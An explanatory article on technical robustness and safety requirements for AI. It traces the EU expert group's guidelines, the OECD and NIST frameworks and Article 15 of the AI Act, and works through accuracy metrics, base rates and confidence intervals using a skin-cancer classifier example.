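# Technical Robustness and Safety Requirements for AI: Accuracy, Resilience, Reliability and Fallback Plans

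## The requirement and its origins

Technical robustness and safety is a requirement that governments, expert bodies and standards organisations place on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system should reliably behave as intended and cause as little unintended harm as possible. The requirement covers how often the system is right, how well it works when conditions change or someone attacks it, how consistent it is, and what happens when it fails.

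The best-known version of the technical robustness and safety requirement is the second of seven in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people, wrote the guidelines for the Commission and presented them on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not legally binding, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 later made much of the second requirement a legal duty for some AI systems.

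### The basic vocabulary

A company building a product to help doctors find skin cancer might collect thousands of photographs of moles, each labelled with a diagnosis, and adjust the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs match the diagnoses well. That function is the *model*. The *system* is everything the doctor works with: the model, the camera, the software that crops the picture, the score above which a warning appears, and the screen. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system broadly in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A system can perform badly even when its model is very good, for example if the cropping software cuts off the edge of the mole.

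The photographs used to train the model are its *training data*. To learn how well the model does on new patients, the company needs *test data*, meaning photographs that were not used in training. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) warned that images of the same person must not end up in both sets, because the test set would then be worthless. If each set contained a photograph of the same patient's back, the model could succeed on the test photograph partly by recognizing the patient.

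A *metric* is a rule for turning test results into a number, such as the share of cancers that the system flags. A system can score perfectly on that metric by flagging every mole. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends measures that include the rates of both false alarms and misses. It also recommends describing the test method and using a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. NIST leaves the choice of metric and the pass mark to human judgement.

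The AI Act defines three further terms. The company is the *provider* because it develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The hospital is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. (The OECD has a looser term, "AI actors", for everyone who plays an active part in a system's life from design to retirement.) The *intended purpose* is the use for which the provider designed the system, including its context and conditions. Here it might be helping dermatologists check moles on adults, in a clinic, with one type of camera. A pharmacist who used the system with a phone to check a mole on a child's arm would be using it outside its intended purpose.

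### The four parts

The expert group's definition requires developers to anticipate and prevent risks, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm" and prevent unacceptable harm. The same should hold when the operating environment changes, or when other agents, human or artificial, act against the system. The group also calls for protecting people's physical and mental integrity in the same passage, which PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* quotes in a guide to data protection. The group does not say how to distinguish unacceptable harm, which should be prevented, from unintended harm that should only be minimised.

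The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* divides the requirement into four parts, the first of which is *resilience to attack and security*. Like all software, AI systems have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. Attackers may target the data, for instance by adding corrupted examples to the training set, or they may target the model or the underlying software and hardware. A successful attack can change the system's decisions or shut it down. The group also wants developers to consider unintended uses and people who would abuse the system. Its draft mentioned that neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI, can be led to classify a school bus as an ostrich by small changes to the values in an image.

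The second part is *fallback plan and general safety*. A fallback plan takes over when there is a problem. In the group's two examples, the system switches from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or asks for a human operator before continuing. These plans work only if someone has already written the rules or an operator is available. General safety means that the system does its job without harming living beings or the environment. The group asks for processes to assess the risks and for safety measures in proportion to them.

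The group defines *accuracy* as a system's ability to make correct judgements, such as sorting information into the right categories or making correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where errors are unavoidable, it wants the system to indicate how likely they are. It considers high accuracy especially important where a system directly affects human lives. It specifies no metric or target figure, so the provider has to supply both.

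The last part is *reliability and reproducibility*. A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. A reproducible system behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions. A system can be reproducible without being reliable. The skin-cancer product might give the same wrong answer to the same photograph every time, which makes the error easy to study but doesn't help the patient.

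A good result on one part is weak evidence about the others. Suppose the skin-cancer system does very well in the clinic where the company tested it. Then the clinic buys a new camera with slightly warmer colours, and the system starts to miss cancers. Or a patient who wants a clean report for a life insurer alters the photograph in ways no doctor would notice, and the system passes a dangerous mole as harmless. Or the server fails, and nobody can read the pictures because the clinic gave up its dermatologist's hours when the system arrived. After any of these failures, the company could rerun its accuracy test on a working server with the original photographs and get the same excellent score.

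The camera is hard to place in the group's scheme because none of the four parts is specifically about changed conditions. The general definition covers them by including changes in the operating environment, and reliability covers them by including a range of situations.

### From the draft to the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its draft on 18 December 2018 as a working document for consultation. At that stage, trustworthy AI had two components. The first was "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, applicable law and core values, and the second was technical robustness and reliability. The group's reason for the second was that even with good intentions, people who have not mastered the technology can cause harm by accident.

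The draft derived ten requirements from these components, which the group listed alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. Robustness was eighth and safety ninth. Robustness already had the four parts, in a different order: reliability and reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack, and a fallback plan. Safety was one short paragraph about a system doing what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. It described harm to users as harm to their physical integrity, and the final text added mental integrity.

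The consultation drew more than 500 comments. In the final version, trustworthy AI had three components instead of two: it should be lawful, ethical and robust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also broadened the third component, asking that systems be robust from a social as well as a technical perspective, with due regard for the context and environment in which they operate. It reduced the ten requirements to seven, largely through mergers, one of which produced "technical robustness and safety". Robustness is therefore both one of the three components and part of one of the seven requirements.

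Some of the smaller edits changed the meaning more than the mergers did. The draft described an AI with a fallback plan as "secure", which made the plan sound like a defence against intruders. The final text links the plan to safety instead, so it covers failures from any cause. The draft also used "reproducibility" for both independent confirmation of a result and consistency "across different situations, computational frameworks and input data". The final text keeps the word for the first idea and moves most of the second to "reliability". This helps anyone writing a test, because testing reproducibility requires holding all conditions fixed, while testing reliability requires varying them.

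The group doubted from the start that ordinary software testing would be enough, because these systems are not fully deterministic (the same input may give different outputs). In the draft, it recommended testing early and repeatedly, especially after deployment, and testing the whole system as well as any ready-made models inside it. It also recommended using several metrics and a diverse group of testers. Where feasible, it said, developers should consider deliberate attacks on the system and rewards for people who find flaws. It also suggested a mechanism for shutting down safely and resuming work after a forced shutdown.

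In July 2020 the group followed the guidelines with a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. It did not reissue the guidelines, and the 2019 text still stands.

### The OECD principle and the NIST characteristics

Ministers of the OECD countries adopted their Recommendation on 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the expert group presented its guidelines. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and is a political commitment without legal force. Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the OECD does not specify how much.

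The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated only the definition of an AI system. The revision of 3 May 2024 was broader, and the OECD (2024) attributed it to the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. Another new paragraph calls for mechanisms to bolster the integrity of information, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression. The OECD also moved the text on traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to the principle on accountability.

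The power to override a system is close to a fallback plan but not the same. A hospital that can switch off a faulty skin-cancer system has the mechanism that the OECD asks for, but it still needs someone to examine its patients' moles.

The American list is in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Three of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI cover roughly the same ground as the European requirement: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others and includes accuracy and robustness in it, but warns that these two can be in tension. Most of the framework's definitions come from ISO and IEC, which jointly write international technical standards for AI.

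| Part | High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019 | OECD, as revised in 2024 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct judgements, predictions and decisions | Not in the principle | Closeness of results to the true values |
| Performance in changed conditions | No heading; in the general definition and under "reliability" | "Robust": functions appropriately, also in adverse conditions | "Robustness" or "generalizability" |
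| Resistance to attack | "Resilience to attack and security" | "Secure", also under foreseeable misuse | "Secure"; "resilience" covers adverse events of any kind |
| Reliability | Works properly over a range of inputs and situations | Not in the principle | Works without failure for a given time under given conditions |
| Reproducibility | Same behaviour under the same conditions | Not in the principle | Not among the characteristics |
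| Fallback | Rule-based procedure or human operator | Override, repair or decommissioning | Graceful degradation; shutdown or human intervention |
| Safety | Paired with the fallback plan | No unreasonable safety risks | A characteristic of its own |

Readers are most likely to misunderstand the vocabulary, because the sources use "robustness" differently. The expert group treats reliability as one part of technical robustness. NIST treats robustness as a single property, the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks (DIS 24029-3) cites the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, which reverses the expert group's order by making robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. Robustness is easier to test in the narrow sense of how far performance holds when inputs, components or conditions differ from those of normal testing.

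The definitions of "reliability" differ too. Under NIST's definition, a skin-cancer system is reliable if it runs for a year without a fault on the one camera its specification allows. The expert group would also want to know how it performs with other cameras, lighting and patients. NIST defines "resilience" more broadly than the expert group, which uses the word in connection with attacks. NIST extends it to any unexpected adverse event or change, so a system that degrades "safely and gracefully" during a power cut in the clinic may count as resilient. NIST's definition of security includes resilience, as well as avoiding attacks, protecting against them and responding to them. A hospital purchase contract that says only "the system shall be robust and resilient" therefore leaves it unclear what the hospital requires.

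NIST and the OECD differ more deeply on how far the provider's responsibility extends. NIST wants robustness to cover even uses that nobody initially anticipated. The system should perform as intended under expected uses, and in an unexpected setting it should at least keep potential harm to people low. For the pharmacist with the phone, this could mean that the system rejects the picture instead of scoring it. The OECD's principle 1.4 extends only to foreseeable use and misuse, while a separate principle on human rights and democratic values addresses uses outside the intended purpose.

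The American framework is now being revised. In July 2025 the White House directed NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing the references to misinformation runs against the OECD's 2024 revision, which added information integrity to its robustness principle. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general. Until NIST finalizes the draft, version 1.0 remains the latest final version, and the definitions it borrowed from ISO and IEC exist independently of either version.

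## From guideline to legal duty

In 2019, a company could ignore the expert group's second requirement without breaking any law. The corresponding part of the AI Act is Article 15, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Once it applies, a provider that ignores it will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

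The change from guideline to law took five years. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper that proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, including one on robustness and accuracy. It proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out that most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Recital 27 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, recommends the 2019 guidelines as a basis for codes of conduct.

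The guidelines were meant for all AI systems, while Article 15 applies only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The skin-cancer system is high-risk for this second reason, since diagnostic software is a medical device. A spam filter is not high-risk for either reason.

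### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text, which has five paragraphs. Papers that follow the 2021 proposal number them differently because the proposal had only four. Legislators later added the current paragraph 2, which moved the rule on attacks from paragraph 4 to paragraph 5.

**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define "appropriate", but other provisions narrow it. Under Article 8 and recital 74, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance.

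The skin-cancer company therefore cannot defend a weak product by saying that moles are hard to read if comparable products read them well. It still chooses the pass mark, but it cannot run the test first and then set the mark just below the result. The lifecycle wording extends the duty beyond the sale. If accuracy falls after two years because clinics have changed their cameras, the company may be in breach even though the system passed every test at launch.

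Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than the provider, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". It must work with bodies such as metrology authorities, which are responsible for the science and law of measurement. Recital 74 mentions EU law on measuring instruments, which sets a maximum permissible error for a shop's scales, but there is no equivalent for a skin-cancer classifier.

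**Paragraph 3** requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels. If the skin-cancer system was validated on one type of camera and another could lower its accuracy, the instructions should include a warning. The hospital can then compare the declared figures with its own results.

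**Paragraph 4** covers robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The 2021 proposal required systems to be "resilient", and the change to the final wording reflects the fact that no system withstands everything. Providers must take organisational as well as technical measures. For example, a clinic's staff might need a procedure for retaking blurred photographs. Recital 75 also mentions "unexpected situations", the closest these provisions come to covering the new camera.

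The same paragraph allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when it detects certain anomalies or the system leaves predetermined boundaries.

The rest of paragraph 4 concerns systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Suppose doctors biopsy only the moles that the skin-cancer system flags, and the company uses the biopsy results to retrain it. The cancers it missed never enter the new training data as cancers, so the system has little chance to learn from its worst errors and may become more confident in them.

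**Paragraph 5** covers deliberate attacks. Systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack specific to AI:

- *data poisoning*, or manipulating the training data;
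- *model poisoning*, or manipulating ready-made components that the developer uses in training;
- *adversarial examples*, or inputs designed to cause a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information that should stay secret.

The paragraph also mentions "model flaws" without explaining them. Recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside the article, also includes the underlying computer infrastructure, such as the clinic's server, which an attacker can break into without knowing anything about neural networks.

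Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law that sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, if its declaration of conformity covers the relevant points. Recital 77 makes clear that this does not extend to accuracy or robustness. The skin-cancer company cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

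### The technical file

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must also draw up the technical documentation described in Annex IV and keep it for ten years afterwards.

Much of Annex IV concerns testing. The provider has to describe its validation and test procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics it used for accuracy and robustness. It must include the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It also has to describe its cybersecurity measures, the system's limitations, and any planned changes to the system.

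Three items bear directly on the meaning of "appropriate". The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system. It must also state the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used, and record any trade-offs it made in meeting the legal requirements. If the skin-cancer system works less well on dark skin, the company has to document that gap rather than report only an overall figure.

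The file goes to regulators and outside assessors, while the hospital normally sees only the instructions for use. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

### What became of the 2019 requirement

The legislators kept most of the expert group's subject matter but moved some of it outside Article 15 and weakened other parts.

| 2019 guidelines | AI Act | What changed |
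|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with an indication of how likely errors are | Article 15(1) and (3) | Providers declare general levels of accuracy; Article 15 does not require an error estimate for each output |
| Resilience to attack | Article 15(5) | The Act names types of attack and limits the duty to attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Unintended use and abuse | Article 9 | Part of risk management, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse |
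| Fallback plan | Article 15(4) | Optional: one possible way to achieve robustness |
| General safety | Article 9 | Covers health, safety and fundamental rights; harm to the environment drops out |
| Reliability | Article 15(1) | Becomes consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |
| Reproducibility | None | Left out, although signed test reports make it easier to repeat a test |
| Not mentioned | Article 15(4) | New duty on feedback loops |

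The change to fallback plans could matter most in practice. The expert group wanted systems to have safeguards that enable a fallback plan, but under Article 15 a provider can argue that it has made its system robust by other means. Article 14, on human oversight, partly makes up for this by requiring that people can interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. As with the OECD's override mechanism, someone still has to do the system's work once it has stopped.

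### How standards supply the detail

Article 15 does not specify how many photographs a provider should test or which attacks it should try. In EU product law, legislators state the results a product must achieve, and technical standards describe ways to achieve them. The EU has long used this method for toys, machinery and medical devices.

On 22 May 2023, before the legislators had agreed on the Act, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), to write AI standards. The Commission lists ten areas covered by the request, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items. The original deadline was 30 April 2025.

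JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft. A finished draft goes to "enquiry", in which the national bodies comment and vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

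Citation gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission's revised request limits this presumption to the requirements that the cited standards, or parts of them, cover. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one must describe its own solution in the technical file and be ready to defend it.

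By December 2026, no cited standard covered any part of Article 15. Only EN 18286, on quality management systems, had completed the process under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it.

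EN 18286 describes how a provider should set up and maintain its procedures, which is the subject of Article 17. The Commission asked for a new standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals and definitions. A company could follow EN 18286 and still sell a skin-cancer system that misses too many cancers. The presumption of conformity would cover its quality management but not the system's accuracy.

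The standards for Article 15 are further behind. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has been in enquiry since May 2026. Accuracy and robustness shared one draft part until August 2026, when the committee gave them separate projects. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists 4 August as the start date for the accuracy project, planned as EN 18229-4. DIN gives the same date for the robustness project, planned as EN 18229-5.

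The two projects at the centre of Article 15 therefore formally started more than three years after the Commission's request.

### The new dates

The EU postponed the duty partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, attributes a heavier burden than expected to "the delayed preparation of standards" and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July.

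Most of the high-risk rules, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The new dates, which stood in the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) before publication, are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as exam scoring or credit scoring;
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk under product law, such as the skin-cancer system.

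The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of standards and other support. The legislators set fixed dates instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Companies can now plan around those dates, but Article 15 will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The timetable is tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to application. If the accuracy and robustness standards move at the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by about the end of August 2027 for providers to rely on them on 2 December. That would leave less than thirteen months from the start of the projects for drafting, enquiry and adoption, and three months for providers to use the adopted standards.

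The amended Act also exempts many existing products. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A skin-cancer system that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market unchanged for years without having to meet Article 15, although medical-device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

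The legislators moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's annex covering products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, so Article 15 will not directly bind the maker of an AI-controlled industrial press. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect all the design requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards cited under the AI Act.

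Narrower exemptions could apply to other products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives at least as much protection as particular AI Act requirements, and it may then limit those requirements. Article 15 is among the provisions it can limit, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are not directly subject to Article 15, because the Act regulates systems by risk and these models by capability, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. But if a provider builds such a model into a high-risk system, the whole system must meet the article's requirements. Whether the article applies to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also depends on their use. The 2026 regulation mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for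 the competence of outside assessors, but creates no separate robustness duty for it.

### The dispute over open wording

Article 15 contains no figure for deciding whether a skin-cancer system may miss six cancers in a hundred. Some see this as good drafting, while others think the legislators left the most important decision to someone else.

One argument for leaving numerical thresholds out of Article 15 is that it has to cover exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no single metric or threshold suits all of them. Another is that technology changes faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Article 15 will first apply more than six years later. A numerical threshold set in 2021 would probably be out of date by now, and changing it would have required another law.

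The defenders therefore conclude that the law should state results and that people with technical knowledge should work out how to measure them. For the same reason, they accept a large role for companies. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants in standard-setting and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Finally, the defenders argue that the arrangement has safeguards, since the Commission reviews each standard before citing it and an authority can still challenge a product that follows one.

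Critics can accept the points about variety and changing technology and still deny that technical knowledge is enough to decide what is appropriate. If the skin-cancer company lowers the score at which a warning appears, the system will catch more cancers but also send more healthy people for biopsies. An engineer can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth one cancer found early, and that is a value judgement that no measurement can settle.

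Under the present system, if a standard sets a threshold, the standards committee decides how much error people must tolerate. If the standard only describes how to choose and document a threshold, the decision falls to the provider, which has a commercial interest in where the threshold is set.

Critics also say that the committee does not represent the people AI errors will harm. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 and found that only 9% came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. The exact shares are uncertain because the Commission replied that the full list of registered members was longer than the group's, but both sides agree that industry has the majority.

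BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, concludes that some questions should never go to such committees. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asks the EU to bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also asks for laws substantive enough that standards organisations do not have too much discretion in interpreting them.

The variety of AI uses is a good reason not to write one number into Article 15. It is a weaker reason for letting a private committee choose the thresholds, because public bodies could also set different ones for different uses. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" under certain conditions, including when suitable standards are missing. Systems that meet these specifications would get the same presumption of conformity, and a public body would be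 answerable for the content. But the Commission would need the expertise to write them, and much of it is in the companies.

Another complaint is that people may have to pay to find out in detail what the law requires, because national standards bodies sell the standards. A March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice partly weakened this objection by finding an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. However, the European Ombudsman notes that the ruling covers finished and approved standards. The Court took no position on documents from the drafting stage, such as agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The accuracy and robustness standards are still being drafted.

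Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the administration of EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, supports part of the critics' case. In it, she says the committee's work involves "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. She adds that following standards can in practice be the only way for a company to show compliance, and that the Court considers them part of EU law even though private organisations write them.

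The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the organisations produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission had also refused to share meeting minutes with the public, citing data protection and copyright.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps in its dealings with the standards organisations. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a non-binding request to the Commission for more openness in how those organisations develop AI standards. The accuracy and robustness projects had begun less than four months earlier,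 so greater openness could still affect how the committee writes the standards.

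## Accuracy

Engineers usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of a system's outputs that are correct, also called the *accuracy rate*. Article 15 uses the word more broadly to mean how well a system performs its intended task, judged by whatever measures suit that task. A provider that confuses the two meanings can give a high score to a system that is useless for its task.

In early 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that the text relied on accuracy metrics, although a cancer detector with high "accuracy" may still miss a fatal number of cancers. The Commission later addressed this problem in its request for standards, defining accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed to perform and warning against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch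 et al., 2026) starts from this definition and examines what a provider has to decide before it can call a system accurate enough.

### The metrics and the base rate

Suppose clinics photograph 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. A system that always answers "benign" would be right about the other 9,980, giving it an accuracy of 99.8%, but it would miss all 20 melanomas.

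A second, sensitive system flags 19 of the 20 melanomas but also wrongly flags 10% of the benign moles, which makes 998 false alarms. Its accuracy rate is only 90%, almost ten points below that of the useless system. A third, cautious system flags just 20 moles, of which 10 are melanomas. Its accuracy rate is 99.8%, the same as that of the useless system.

Other metrics separate the three. They all start from four counts: true positives (TP, melanomas the system flags), false negatives (FN, melanomas it misses), false positives (FP, benign moles it flags) and true negatives (TN, benign moles it clears).

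| Metric | Formula | Always "benign" | Sensitive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rate | (TP + TN) / all moles | 99.8% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | No alarms to judge | 1.9% | 50% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0 by convention | 3.7% | 50% |

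The sensitive system has very low precision, since 998 of its 1,017 alarms are false. This is mostly because of the *base rate*, the share of moles that are melanomas. There are 499 benign moles for every melanoma, so a false alarm on one benign mole in ten produces about 50 false alarms per melanoma. If a specialist clinic used the same system on 10,000 suspicious moles, of which 2,000 were melanomas, and recall and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag 1,900 melanomas and 800 benign moles, a precision of 70%. In practice, recall and specificity might also change, because the moles that reach a specialist are harder to judge. A hospital therefore learns little from a precision figure in the instructions for use unless the provider also gives the base rate.

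Most systems calculate a score for each mole and raise an alarm above some threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all possible thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole:

AUROC = (pairs in which the melanoma scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

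With 20 melanomas and 9,980 benign moles, there are 199,600 pairs. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because every pair contains one melanoma and one benign mole, the base rate does not affect AUROC. This makes it convenient for comparing models but risky for judging a product. If the sensitive system gave only two scores, one for flagged moles and one for the rest, its AUROC would be 0.925, but 98 of every 100 alarms would still be false.

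### Writing an accuracy requirement

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what level to accept.

The choice of metric depends on which errors matter. The accuracy rate gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a needless referral, though few people would consider them equally bad. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, advises providers to base their metrics on the system's intended purpose and identified risks. It also recommends comparing the system with trivial alternatives, such as one that always gives the most common answer, but not only with those.

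An example from AESIA shows how easily a metric can fail to measure the relevant risk. The agency imagines a system that sorts true complaints from false ones, where the risk is that a true complaint is misclassified and the person who made it is not treated properly. One of the metrics it chooses is AUROC, which measures how well the system ranks complaints, but not how many true ones it dismisses at the threshold in use. Recall for true complaints would measure that directly.

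One way to account for the difference in harm is to multiply one type of error by a factor, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call U. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm from a system's errors is U × FN + FP. This is 20U for the always-benign system, U + 998 for the sensitive one and 10U + 10 for the cautious one. The always-benign system does the least harm if U is below 1, the cautious one if U is between 1 and about 110, and the sensitive one if U is higher, so most of the disagreement about which system is "more accurate" is about the value of U.

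The provider then has to decide whether to merge several metrics into one. The F1 score merges precision and recall, and a more general version has a parameter, β, that gives recall more weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The parameter is hard to interpret. At β = 2, a common choice for people who care more about recall, the sensitive system scores 9% and the cautious one 50%. The sensitive system scores higher only when β exceeds 7.4. A provider could believe that a missed melanoma is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, use F2 because it "favours recall", and still choose the system that misses half the cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that separate figures serve regulators and deployers better. But the provider still has to decide which errors matter more when it sets a minimum for each figure.

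### How many melanomas are enough

The third choice, how to measure, starts with the test data. Developers often use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of certain properties, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. Matching several properties at once quickly becomes difficult, because two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 combinations, and 20 melanomas can cover at most 20 of them. Developers may then match each property separately rather than in combination, so they don't learn how the system performs on, say, older women with dark skin. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set, as the expert group's draft advised, makes matching even harder.

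The size of the test matters as much as its make-up. The sensitive system found 19 of 20 melanomas, so the company might advertise a recall of 95%. A *confidence interval* shows how far chance alone could have moved that figure. The standard exact method finds the lowest true recall that could plausibly give such a good result. It sets this lower limit at 75.1%, because a system with that recall would find 19 or more of 20 melanomas only 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper limit of 99.9%. The result is therefore compatible with a system that misses one melanoma in four or one that misses fewer than one in 700.

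Only the melanomas count towards recall, so the total of 10,000 photographs does not make the recall estimate more precise. It does narrow the interval for specificity, which runs from about 89.4% to 90.6%. If the company tested 200 melanomas and found 190, the interval for recall would shrink to about 91% to 98%. At the original base rate, it would have to photograph 100,000 moles to collect that many melanomas.

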